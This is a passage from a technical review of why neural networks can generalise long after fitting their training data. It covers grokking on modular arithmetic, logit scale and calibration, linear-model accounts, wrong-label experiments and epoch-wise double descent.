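The spikes occur because rounding interacts with Adam, a widely used training algorithm that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. As long as rounding sets the gradients for right answers to zero, this average shrinks. If a few examples then fall back below the threshold, their gradients become nonzero again, and Adam divides them by a very small number and takes a huge step. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that computing only the logits and loss in float64 removes the spikes. Some researchers had suspected that these spikes, known as slingshots, cause late generalisation, because they often coincided with jumps in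 evaluation accuracy.

Rounding can therefore stop, slow or disrupt generalisation, but generalisation can be delayed without it. Nanda et al. and Varma et al. had already used float64 to avoid these errors, as Barron et al. note, and their networks still generalised late. Networks trained with squared-error loss can also generalise late, although that loss involves no softmax and very large logits would increase the loss.

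### Whether simplification comes first

Many measures of a network's complexity fall at about the time it generalises, so some researchers think that simplification causes the improvement. One such measure is effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the sudden drop in evaluation loss comes when the weights start to become low-rank.

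In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, effective rank fell fastest shortly after the network generalised, however late that was. The timing of this fall correlated at 0.99 with the step at which evaluation accuracy reached 95%. Over the same stage of training, one main matrix lost about 60% of its effective rank in networks that generalised and 15 to 23% in networks that memorised but never generalised.

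Mehendale and Chopra then limited the rank of that matrix from the start by writing it as the product of two thinner matrices. If low rank helped a network find the rule, these networks should have generalised sooner. Writing the matrix as a product changes how a network trains even when its rank isn't limited, so they also trained networks with a full-rank product.

| Main input matrix | Runs that generalised | Average step of those runs |
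|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix, no limit | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| Product, no limit | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| Product, 32 directions | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| Product, 24 directions | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Product, 16 directions | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| Product, 8 directions | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |

The finished solution needs only about 13 directions in this matrix, so rank limits of 16 or more left enough room for it. None of these limits made generalisation happen earlier on average, and the tighter ones made it less reliable. Similar limits on the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising. In a simpler network, writing the matrix as a product made generalisation seven to eight times faster even at full rank, so without the full-rank comparison the speed-up would have seemed to come from low rank.

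Mehendale and Chopra conclude that falling rank is a sign of the transition, not its cause. They could have missed a small benefit, since they had five runs per setting and results varied widely between runs. A network may also need more directions to find a solution than to represent it, so the result does not rule out every kind of pressure towards simplicity. Bertolotti and Cazzola cite work in which penalising a different measure, based on how far the weights can be compressed, shortened the delay.

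### What the network was doing on the plateau

The explanations give different pictures of the plateau, and only one of them requires a circuit that stores the training answers.

| Explanation | What happens on the plateau | Does it require stored answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | The rule slowly grows and takes over from a memorising circuit | Yes |
| Weight norm | The weights shrink while the network continues to fit its training set | No |
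| Lazy to rich training | The features begin to change after an early fit with nearly fixed ones | No |
| Growing logits | The network becomes more confident, with little change in its answers | No |
| Rounding errors | More and more training examples stop pushing up the right answer | No |

Nanda and colleagues trained their networks with cross-entropy and weight decay, and circuit efficiency best fits the rise in excluded loss during the plateau. Power and colleagues trained their division network without weight decay, and growing logits would explain why it became more confident in its wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues used neither weight decay nor cross-entropy, and the slow change of features is the most convincing explanation for the delay in their networks.

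Bertolotti and Cazzola conclude that the proposed mechanisms are compatible and may act at different stages of training. This is plausible because a network could fit its data lazily, spend a long time scaling up its logits and only then shift to a more efficient circuit. Their conclusion also means the same pair of loss curves can come from different processes.

The lazy account most changes how we interpret the first phase. A lazy network predicts from the similarity between a new input and its training examples, as measured by its initial features. On a task that suits those features, it would generalise well from the start. It fails on modular arithmetic because the features don't suit the task, so the failure is not evidence that the network stored each answer separately. Varma and colleagues assume a memorising circuit, but they measured its efficiency in networks trained on random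 labels, which can only be memorised. Those measurements don't settle whether a network trained on correct labels stores its answers in the same way during the plateau.

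## Late falls without a change of strategy

Most explanations of the plateau do not require a circuit that stores the training answers, but they still assume that the network reaches a better solution before evaluation loss falls. Some late falls do not require this. The network may only have become less confident in the same answers, or a slow process that began at the first step may finally have finished.

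### The same answers at a lower loss

Take a two-class task on which a classifier gets 90% of the evaluation examples right. Suppose that on every example, the logit of the class it picks exceeds the other logit by the same margin m. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)) on a right answer and m more than that on a wrong one, so the average is

evaluation loss = ln(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.1m

| Margin | Probability on the chosen class | Evaluation accuracy | Evaluation loss |
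|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 90% | 0.51 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 90% | 0.41 |

At a margin of 10, the loss is higher than the 0.69 the classifier would get by giving each class half the probability. Shrinking the margin to 2.2 cuts the loss by two thirds without changing any answers. The loss is lowest at 2.2 because the classifier's confidence matches its success rate there. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls such a classifier calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right.

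In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split evaluation loss into two parts. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible adjustment of the output probabilities, and calibration error is the rest. At a margin of 10, refinement error is 0.33 and calibration error is 0.67. Only a fall in refinement error means that the outputs contain more information about the right answer. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, Berta and colleagues found that the two errors reached their minima at different times.

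Shrinking the logits also raises training loss if the classifier gets every training example right. With a margin of 10 on each example, training loss is 0.00005, and cutting the margin to 2.2 raises it to 0.105. This rise would be easy to notice, unless the training margins started out much larger. Cutting a margin of 30 by the same proportion would leave training loss at about 0.001.

### Why logits grow, and what shrinks them

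Without weight decay, a linear classifier's weights keep growing after it fits its training set. Soudry and colleagues proved this and also showed that the direction of the weights approaches that of the separator with the largest margin. If this separator gets even one evaluation example wrong, the classifier becomes more and more confident in that mistake, and evaluation loss eventually grows as the logarithm of the number of steps. The share of wrong answers may fall in the meantime.

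The convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10 behaved this way. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its evaluation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using the error on withheld data, not the loss, to decide when to stop. Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, whose error fell from 29% to 27% while its evaluation loss rose.

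Weight decay works against this growth. In a two-layer network without bias terms, roughly halving every weight cuts the margin from 10 to 2.2. But the gradient of the training loss opposes the decay more strongly as the margins shrink, so the logits settle where the two balance. Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay kept improving calibration well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy.

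Temperature scaling has a similar effect without further training. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature, which researchers choose to minimise the loss on withheld data. In the two-class example, a temperature of about 4.5 lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.33.

Temperature scaling can remove a second fall in evaluation loss. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, trained an image network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 40% of the images. Evaluation loss fell, rose and fell again during training, but temperature scaling at each epoch removed this double descent. The best temperature rose over the run, which means the network was growing more overconfident. In some other runs, temperature scaling produced a double descent that was absent from the raw loss, so a changing logit scale can hide a late fall as well as create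 one.

The scale of the logits affects how fast a network learns as well as the loss measured. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) changed the temperature during training with cross-entropy and found that this altered the delay before generalisation, but not the time needed to fit the training set. Raising the weight norm changed the delay by a factor of 3.4 under cross-entropy and by 1.7 to 1.9 under squared error, where the logit scale played no part. So the improvement after a delay can be real even when the logit scale explains the delay's length.

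### One error vector, two measures

Accuracy can also rise late in a model that uses the same strategy throughout training. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) derived this for linear regression in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*. Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers with variance 1, and the target is T · x, where T is a fixed list of hidden weights. A model with weights S learns from N examples by gradient descent on the squared error, without weight decay.

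All the model's mistakes come from one error vector, D = S − T, because its output on x is off by D · x. Averaging the squared mistakes over the training inputs and over fresh inputs gives

training loss = DᵀΣD

evaluation loss = DᵀD

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. Fresh inputs vary equally in all directions, so their covariance matrix is the identity and drops out of the second formula.

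1. Suppose the training inputs have variance ν in some direction. Gradient descent shrinks the error in that direction in proportion to exp(−2ηνt), where η is the learning rate and t the number of steps.
2. The squared error in that direction counts in full towards evaluation loss, but training loss multiplies it by ν.
3. An error in a direction of low variance therefore costs little training loss and takes a long time to disappear, while doing as much harm on new inputs as any other.

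In an example with η = 0.01, the initial error is 1 in each of two directions, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the error in the first direction is gone. The error in the second still adds 0.67 to evaluation loss, but only 0.0067 to training loss.

How low the variances go depends on the ratio r = d/N. For large random datasets with r below 1, they lie between (1 − √r)² and (1 + √r)². The lowest is 0.47 when r is 0.1 and 0.0026 when r is 0.9, when there are barely enough examples to pin down the weights. Late in training, the directions near this minimum dominate both losses. The two then fall at about the same rate, with evaluation loss higher by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². The delay is the time that evaluation loss needs to make up this factor:

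delay ≈ ln[1/(1 − √r)] / [2η(1 − √r)²]

At a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives a delay of about 41 steps when r is 0.1 and about 56,000 when r is 0.9. The delay grows without limit as r approaches 1. The formula is exact only in the limit of a very strict standard for a correct answer. For the looser standard in Levi and colleagues' experiments, solving their equations directly gives a delay of roughly 20,000 steps at r = 0.9.

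### Why a smooth fall can look sudden

Regression has no right and wrong answers, so Levi and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a threshold of 0.001. The mistakes follow a bell curve whose variance equals the loss, which means that accuracy depends on the loss alone. It reaches 95% when the loss drops to a quarter of the threshold. Their equations give the following course of training for r = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01:

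| Step | Training loss | Evaluation loss | Training accuracy | Evaluation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.25 | 13% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.051 | 66% | 11% |
| 3,000 | 0.00017 | 0.017 | 98% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0025 | 100% | 47% |
| 30,000 | 0.0000003 | 0.00009 | 100% | 99.9% |

Evaluation loss has been falling since the first step, although the accuracies at step 3,000 look like those of a network that has memorised its training set and learned almost nothing else. Nothing in the model's training changes when the loss passes the threshold. Levi and colleagues conclude that the late rise in evaluation accuracy is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy" and does not mark a transition from memorisation to understanding.

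*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) similarly qualifies its description of grokking, in which the jump is abrupt "at least under a particular metric such as accuracy". In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) fitted S-shaped curves to training and evaluation accuracy and compared their steepest slopes. By the chain rule, the slope of accuracy is the slope of the loss times the sensitivity of accuracy to the loss. That sensitivity is about the same no matter when the loss crosses the threshold, but the loss falls more and more slowly as training continues. Later jumps should therefore be gentler, and they were, both in the linear model and in a small network that computed the parity of a few bits. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same trend in the network.

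The linear model explains late accuracy much better than it explains a late fall in loss. Its evaluation loss never rises, and falls at a rate of 4η times the training loss. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a training loss of 0.001, evaluation loss can drop by only 0.00004 per step. About 95% of the initial evaluation loss is gone by step 1,000, when training accuracy is still far from perfect. In Power and colleagues' division run, by contrast, evaluation loss rose for most of the plateau and then fell from a high level.

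### Weights that the training data never touch

If there are more dimensions than examples, the training inputs do not vary at all in some directions. Gradient descent never corrects the errors in those directions, so evaluation loss levels off. Weight decay changes this, as Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights.

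Their simplest case is a model that has to learn to output zero for every input. With 1,000 randomly initialised weights, 100 training examples, a learning rate of 1 and a decay strength of 0.0001, gradient descent brings the outputs on the training examples close to zero within a few hundred steps. The examples span only 100 directions, so gradient descent leaves the weights' random starting values unchanged in the other 900, and these values cause errors on new inputs. Weight decay shrinks those values by 0.01% per step.

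Evaluation loss depends on the square of these weights, so it falls by about 0.02% per step. About 90% of its level early on the plateau is left after 500 steps, 37% after 5,000 and 0.7% after 25,000. This constant percentage decline looks like a long plateau followed by a steep drop on a logarithmic time axis. The example involves no accuracy threshold, and almost all of the fall comes after training loss is near zero.

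The general theorem covers any target that a linear model can represent exactly with its fixed features, provided there are enough examples, many more features than examples, and weak enough weight decay. Xu and colleagues show that the delay grows in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. A two-layer network they trained to output zero showed the same dependence. They do not have a proof for noisy labels, and with such labels, very weak decay may prevent their method from generalising at all.

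This model memorises at first by the leave-one-out definition. During the late fall in evaluation loss, the weights that fit the data hardly change, while what remains of the random starting point fades. The model has no table of answers to discard, and it does not learn a rule late in training.

### Late falls after a rise

Linear models can also show an evaluation loss that rises before it falls. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) trained a linear classifier on N examples from two classes. The classes differ clearly in one coordinate, the signal, and d other coordinates contain only strong noise. They used the logistic loss, which is the two-class form of cross-entropy, without weight decay.

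If d is more than half of N, the noise coordinates alone are almost certainly enough to separate the training examples. The classifier then relies on them permanently and keeps getting some new examples wrong. If d is less than half of N, the noise cannot separate the training examples, and the classifier eventually reaches perfect accuracy. When d is just below half of N, the noise can almost separate the examples. The weights on the noise coordinates quickly grow large and then level off, and only the signal weight, which keeps growing, can outweigh them.

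The wait is long because that growth is logarithmic. Suppose the noise in the logit has a standard deviation of 5. When the signal contributes 2, about 66% of answers on unseen examples are right, and when it contributes 10, about 98% are. Reaching 10 takes roughly exp(8), or 3,000, times as many steps as reaching 2. Beck and colleagues show that moving d/N towards one half and strengthening the noise can make the delay arbitrarily long.

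*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) extends the result to ratios between 1/2 and 1, where the plain classifier always overfits. With a penalty on large logits, the classifier first overfits and later generalises, and the delay grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero.

This model is closer to the usual account than the regression models are. Beck and colleagues can define an overfitting and a generalising solution exactly, and training stays near the first for a while, then moves to the second. But the signal and noise weights both grow from the start under the same rule, and the signal weights overtake the noise weights, which never shrink back.

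### Gaussian processes and trapped networks

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, looked for delayed generalisation in other kinds of model. Their linear regression needed a very particular set-up, with two training points, one useful input, and three spurious inputs computed from the useful one. The starting weight was 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each spurious one. Evaluation accuracy lagged well behind training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and caught up around epoch 2,000. Without weight decay there was no late improvement.

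Late improvement required a less contrived setup with Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. Training adjusts the measure of similarity, for example how quickly it declines with distance. One task was to find the parity of three bits hidden among 37 irrelevant random numbers. Evaluation accuracy again improved late, but only if the training objective included a penalty on complexity, as before.

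In a third experiment, Miller and colleagues fitted a sine wave with a Gaussian process that had only two adjustable settings, so they could plot its whole path. Only one of three starting points led to a delay. From that point, the process first reached a complicated solution with low error and then drifted to a simple one. This type of Gaussian process uses its training examples for every prediction, both before and after the improvement. It generalised late because its measure of similarity improved, while the stored examples did not change.

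The same paper reports that adding random bits to the inputs of small networks lengthened the delay on six arithmetic tasks, roughly exponentially in the number of bits. Conversely, Prieto and colleagues found that with a lower-dimensional representation of the inputs, modular addition data were harder to overfit and the delay disappeared. Both results fit the idea that the delay depends on how many dimensions the model can use to fit each example. They also show that the delay on a task such as modular addition depends on how researchers present the task to the network, not on the task alone.

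*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* describes a mechanism that produces a sudden change without a memorising solution. Its deep linear network has two features to learn. A penalty on the weights can trap the network into using only one, because any small step towards the second raises the penalised loss. The network learned both features in about 10 epochs from ordinary random weights, but took about 5,500 when the researchers deliberately started it in the trap.

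The randomness of training on small batches lets the network escape. The logarithm of the average escape time rose linearly with batch size divided by learning rate, as it would for a particle that random jolts eventually push over a barrier. In a version with only 25 training examples, training and evaluation error stayed flat for about 1,500 epochs, with evaluation error higher, and then both fell.

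This mechanism is a weak explanation of the standard experiments. Nanda and colleagues and Tian and colleagues used their whole training set in every batch, which removes the randomness that the escape depends on, and their networks still generalised late. Bertolotti and Cazzola's evidence against random search also counts against the idea that late generalisation depends on a chance jolt.

### How much of this applies to modular arithmetic

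These models produce the curve, or large parts of it, without a change of strategy, so we cannot infer such a change from the curve alone. A particular network may still change strategy. Miller and colleagues say that theirs is not the only route to late generalisation.

In modular arithmetic, shrinking the logits can't explain a fall in evaluation loss all the way to zero, because it can't turn wrong answers into right ones. If a network's logits contain no information about which of the 97 possible answers is right, rescaling them can lower the loss only to 4.57, the loss from uniform guessing. A fall from 15 to 4.57 could therefore come entirely from lower confidence, but a further fall to zero requires better answers.

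A linear classifier that receives a and b as separate symbols cannot learn the addition table either. It would score each candidate answer by adding a number that depends on a to another that depends on b. Summed over the whole table, the scores of the right answers would equal the scores of the answers that are one too high, so the right answers could not all score highest. The network must therefore combine a and b non-linearly, and in Nanda and colleagues' transformers the trigonometric circuit did this. As the circuit formed, the networks also came to depend on it for their training answers, which is direct evidence that they changed how they computed those answers.

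Even there, the threshold argument explains part of the suddenness. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so it does not show the steady growth of the rule that Nanda and colleagues measured during the plateau.

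## Whether the memorised examples are dropped

The usual inference ends with the claim that the rule has replaced whatever the network had memorised. Nanda and colleagues' transformers came to depend on the trigonometric circuit for their training answers, which suggests replacement. But a network can use a rule for most equations and still store answers to some. When every label is correct, the rule and the stored answers give the same output, so we can't tell from the outputs whether any stored answers remain.

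### Wrong labels as a test

To distinguish memorising examples from learning the rule, researchers give some training equations wrong labels before training starts. A network that had learned only the rule would never give those labels as answers. The researchers then measure accuracy separately on the correctly labelled training equations, the wrongly labelled ones and the withheld ones.

A network that keeps its memorised answers still matches every training label, including the wrong ones. If it drops those answers and applies the rule to every example, its training accuracy falls because it answers the mislabelled examples correctly.

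The test mainly detects stored exceptions. Once a network has learned the rule, correct labels produce almost no gradient, but wrong labels still produce gradients that train the network to store them. The network may therefore keep the wrong labels without keeping a separate copy of every correct answer.

### Keeping the wrong labels or losing them

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained small networks on half of the addition table modulo 97, about 4,700 equations. In their main example, they replaced 35% of the training labels with random numbers. Each of the network's 500 hidden neurons adds a number that depends on input *a* to one that depends on input *b*, and squares the sum. The square includes the product of those two numbers, which the trigonometric method of addition needs.

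They varied the weight decay and trained for 2,000 steps with the whole training set in every batch:

| Weight decay | Shrinkage per step | Wrong training labels | Evaluation accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | reproduces nearly all | near 100% |
| 5 | 5% | reproduces some | near 100% |
| 15 | 15% | reproduces almost none | near 100% |
| 20 | 20% | at chance | at chance, after reaching 100% |

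These are very strong settings. Even a weight decay of 5 shrinks the weights 50 times as fast as in most of Power and colleagues' experiments.

Without weight decay, the network behaved as if it had learned the rule and its exceptions. With a weight decay of 15, it ended with an evaluation accuracy of 100% and a training accuracy of about 65%, which matched the share of training labels that were correct. It gave the true sums for the wrongly labelled equations, although it had never seen the correct labels for them.

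Doshi and colleagues report that regularised networks first reach high accuracy on both the training and evaluation sets. Training accuracy drops only later, as the networks lose the wrong labels they had memorised. These networks therefore generalised while they still held those labels. The cleanup that Nanda and colleagues observed can improve predictions, but good predictions do not always require it.

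Whether a network can learn the rule and keep the wrong labels also depends on the data. With few training equations or very many wrong labels, the networks fitted all the training equations and stayed at chance on the evaluation set. With plenty of equations, they did not fit some of the wrong labels, even without regularisation. The type of network and training also matters. Wang and colleagues' network needed a little weight decay to generalise at all, even with only 10% random labels.

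### Removing neurons from either end

If a network has learned both a rule and a set of exceptions, they may be stored in different neurons. The rule needs weights that rise and fall in regular waves, as in the trigonometric circuit, so Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by how periodic its weights are. They split the weights into frequencies, calculated each frequency's share of the total squared amplitude, and summed the squared shares. This score, the inverse participation ratio, is 1 if one frequency component has all the amplitude and about 0.01 if all 97 components have equal shares.

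In the network without weight decay, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. The researchers then removed neurons one at a time in two separate tests:

- **Least periodic first.** Accuracy on the wrong labels fell steadily. Accuracy on withheld equations and on correctly labelled training equations stayed high.
- **Most periodic first.** Accuracy on withheld equations fell, and so did accuracy on the correctly labelled training equations. Accuracy on the wrong labels stayed high.

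The second test also suggests that the network stored mainly the answers to the mislabelled equations and calculated the rest. If the non-periodic neurons had stored the whole training set, the network would still have got the correctly labelled equations right without the periodic neurons, but it did not.

With a weight decay of 15, almost all the non-periodic neurons disappeared. Dropout had a similar effect. With batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's output and then multiplies it by a learned factor, the non-periodic neurons remained, but the learned factors reduced their output. All three methods can produce networks that ignore the wrong labels, but only weight decay and dropout removed most of the neurons associated with storing them. A fall in training accuracy therefore shows that a network no longer outputs the wrong labels, but not that it has lost all trace of them.

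Doshi and colleagues also tested one-layer transformers and three-layer networks. Stronger weight decay again favoured the rule and made the input weights more periodic. Dropout and batch normalisation had made the simpler network ignore all the wrong labels, but they did not do so in these networks.

### A rule that the full network hides

Stored answers can also be numerous enough to obscure the rule. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* tests this with two-layer networks trained on half of the addition table modulo 113. Up to 80% of the training labels were wrong.

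The rule is still present in such data. Each possible sum has about 56 training equations, of which about 11 have the right label. The other 45 are spread over 112 wrong answers, so each wrong answer appears less than once on average. But a network that fits every label must also store about 5,100 exceptions, and after 200,000 epochs the full network did badly on withheld equations.

The researchers then extracted the periodic part of the network:

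1. Each hidden neuron has three lists of 113 weights, one for the first number, one for the second and one for the candidate answers.
2. For each neuron, they found the frequency with the largest amplitude in the weights for the candidate answers.
3. They kept only that frequency in all three lists and discarded everything else.

The filtered network reached near-perfect evaluation accuracy. A second network, built from the discarded parts, still reproduced most of the wrong labels but did poorly on withheld equations. The original network had learned the rule, but its memorised answers had masked this.

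The phases of the waves are evidence that the filter does not itself supply the rule, even though it forces every neuron into the periodic form of the known solution. In a network that adds correctly, the phases of the two input numbers' waves must sum to the phase of the answer's wave. Otherwise the neurons' contributions cancel out instead of adding up at the right answer. The filter does not change the phases learned in training, and in the trained networks they closely matched this relation. For subtraction, the phases matched the corresponding relation with a minus sign.

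Selecting whole neurons worked much less well than filtering, though it helped when few labels were wrong. The researchers ranked neurons by how periodic they were, or by the largest contribution they could make to the output, and kept however many gave the best accuracy on a separate set of equations. Many neurons apparently encode both part of the rule and part of the stored answers. The clean split between the two that Doshi and colleagues found, with 35% random labels and neurons that square their input, may not hold for networks in general.

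Filtering by frequency requires researchers to know what form the rule takes. For a network that classifies photographs, nobody knows in advance which component to keep. Another drawback is that the outputs of the two partial networks do not add up to the output of the original.

### Two falls in one training run

Wrong labels produce a different curve in photograph classifiers. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, typically for 4,000 epochs, with up to 20% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. In large networks, evaluation error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern they named epoch-wise double descent. In medium-sized networks, it fell and then rose, following the classical U-shaped curve, and in the smallest it only fell.

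The peak in test error came at about the time training error approached zero, and it was higher with more label noise. With 10% wrong labels, test error could be lower at the end of training than at its first minimum.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peak with effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a given training procedure can fit with close to zero error. This number grows as training gets longer. They expect the peak when it is about equal to the size of the training set, just as Belkin and colleagues' random-feature models did worst when they could only just fit their data. With more training, the network can fit the wrong labels with less harm to its predictions on new data. Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled threshold for "close to zero" and used a training error of 10%.

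None of their tests without added label noise produced a second fall during training. They still argue that noise is only a stand-in for any mismatch between the data and what the network can easily represent. If a fixed but extremely complicated formula had generated the wrong labels, they would be predictable in principle, but a network unable to learn the formula would produce the same curve.

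Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, looked for the smallest amount of label noise that produces the effect. They trained one type of network on CIFAR-10 with between 0 and 10% random labels and ten random starts per setting. The second fall appeared in larger networks once the noise exceeded about 2.5%. At the higher noise levels, the second fall no longer took the error below its first minimum, so stopping early was still better.

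These experiments mostly measure error rather than loss. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) reports the double fall in evaluation loss, for the first time to its authors' knowledge. It does so in networks trained with "flooding", a method that stops training loss from dropping below a chosen level. That level is above zero, so the result is not a late fall in the sense used here.

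### Features learned at different speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, dispute the complexity explanation. They argue that different parts of a network learn at different speeds and that each part has its own U-shaped curve. If these curves reach their low points at different times, their sum can fall, rise and fall again.

They prove this for linear regression with many more examples than weights. Apart from the unavoidable noise, the expected evaluation loss is close to a sum with one term for each feature:

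s(1 − r)²ᵗ + v[1 − (1 − r)ᵗ]²

Here t is the number of steps, s is the loss from not having learned the feature, r is the speed at which the model learns it, and v is the damage from the noise the model fits along with the feature. The first part shrinks as the model learns the feature, and the second grows as it fits the noise.

Take two features with s = 2.25 and v = 1, where the fast one has r = 0.05 and the slow one r = 0.0005:

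| Step | Loss from the fast feature | Loss from the slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 23 | 0.69 | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| 75 | 0.96 | 2.09 | 3.05 |
| 2,400 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The total evaluation loss rises between steps 23 and 75 because the model fits noise through the fast feature. It then falls for a second time because the model learns the slow feature. The model's predictions improve during this second fall, although it never removes the noise it fitted through the fast feature.

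To test the idea on real networks, Heckel and Yilmaz trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. Its last layer learned faster than the others. Giving that layer a smaller learning rate removed the hump and lowered the minimum evaluation error. Slowing the later half of a deeper network also removed the hump. These results are good evidence that relative speeds matter, but they do not completely exclude the complexity explanation, because slowing some layers may also change when the network can fit the wrong labels.

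In a complementary test, Stephenson and Lee removed slow-to-learn features from the images. The second fall disappeared and the networks predicted less well, as one would expect if those features had caused the fall.

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reach a similar explanation from a linear model in which one group of features is much faster to learn than the other. Their model also predicts the effect of regularisation. With strong weight decay, it learns only the fast features and does not overfit. With moderate decay, evaluation error follows a single U-shaped curve, because the decay still blocks the slow features. With little or no decay, the model learns both groups and the error falls twice. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels showed the same three patterns.

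### The second fall with the wrong labels still in place

A single training curve doesn't show what happens to the wrong labels during the second fall. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) therefore tracked correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. They trained three fully connected networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels.

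Up to about epoch 100, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled images. From then until about epoch 7,000, it also fitted the wrong labels, and evaluation loss rose. Evaluation loss then fell again until the run ended at epoch 100,000, while the network continued to reproduce the wrong labels.

This is a direct counterexample to the idea that a late fall means the network has dropped what it memorised, and it concerns evaluation loss rather than error. But the improvement differs from the one in modular arithmetic, where evaluation accuracy rises from chance to nearly 100%. The photograph classifier had already learned much that was useful before it fitted any wrong labels.

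Kubo and colleagues also compared the network's average internal responses to correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class, such as frogs labelled "frog" and frogs labelled as something else. As the network fitted the wrong labels, the two averages moved apart, especially in the layers near the output. Its responses to correctly classified evaluation images stayed close to those for correctly labelled training images. The researchers suggest that this separation lets the network overfit only the wrongly labelled images.

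The two smaller networks show that this explanation is incomplete. They fitted the correct and wrong labels about as well as the largest network, yet their evaluation loss did not fall a second time in a million epochs. The middle-sized network's internal responses also separated the two kinds of image about as strongly as the largest network's. Neither a close fit to the wrong labels nor separate internal responses is enough to produce a second fall.

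The order of learning also varies between experiments. These networks fitted correct labels first, as many earlier image studies had found. In the modular-addition networks of *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, accuracy rose slightly earlier on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. The same happened with handwritten digits when each batch contained the whole training set. So it is not a reliable general law that networks learn the pattern before the exceptions, or that they memorise before they learn the rule.

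### Are double descent and grokking one phenomenon?

Both curves include a late improvement after a period of poor performance, and Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that the same process produces both. In their model, a network learns three kinds of pattern. Heuristics are fast to learn and work fairly well on new data. Overfitting patterns are also fast to learn but work badly on new data. The third kind is slow to learn but works well, and the network eventually relies on it more than on the others.

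The share of training examples that each pattern gets right follows an S-shaped curve over time. If these shares are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

The model produces double descent when the heuristics are good and the slow pattern is only moderately useful, and grokking when the heuristics are poor and the slow pattern is perfect.

Davies and colleagues also looked for signs of each phenomenon in settings where the other is usually studied. In a repeat of the division run, they found a small early peak in evaluation accuracy, because the network quickly learns that 0 divided by anything is 0, which covers only 96 of the 9,312 equations. Accuracy on the rest then dropped below chance. Each non-zero dividend gives each answer only once, so any answer the network saw with that dividend in training is wrong for the withheld equations with the same dividend.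 They also trained transformers of different widths on division for 400,000 steps. As width increased, evaluation loss fell, rose steeply around the size at which the network could fit its training set, and then fell again.

This evidence supports a family resemblance more than a single mechanism. Three adjustable curves can imitate many shapes, so it is not very surprising that they can imitate these two. There are also several differences to explain:

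- **Noise.** The photograph classifiers needed wrong labels for a second fall over time. Modular arithmetic produces a late fall when every label is correct.
- **Timing.** In double descent, the turn comes close to the point at which the network first fits its training set. In grokking, it can come a hundred times later, which is why Power and colleagues considered the two distinct.
- **Weight decay.** It can prevent the second fall in photograph classifiers by blocking slow features, but it usually speeds up generalisation in modular arithmetic. Davies and colleagues suggest that in arithmetic it mainly hinders memorisation, and present this as speculation.

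The model also can't represent a network dropping memorised examples, as in the networks where Doshi and colleagues saw training accuracy fall from 100% to 65%. Its S-shaped curves only rise, so its training accuracy can never fall.

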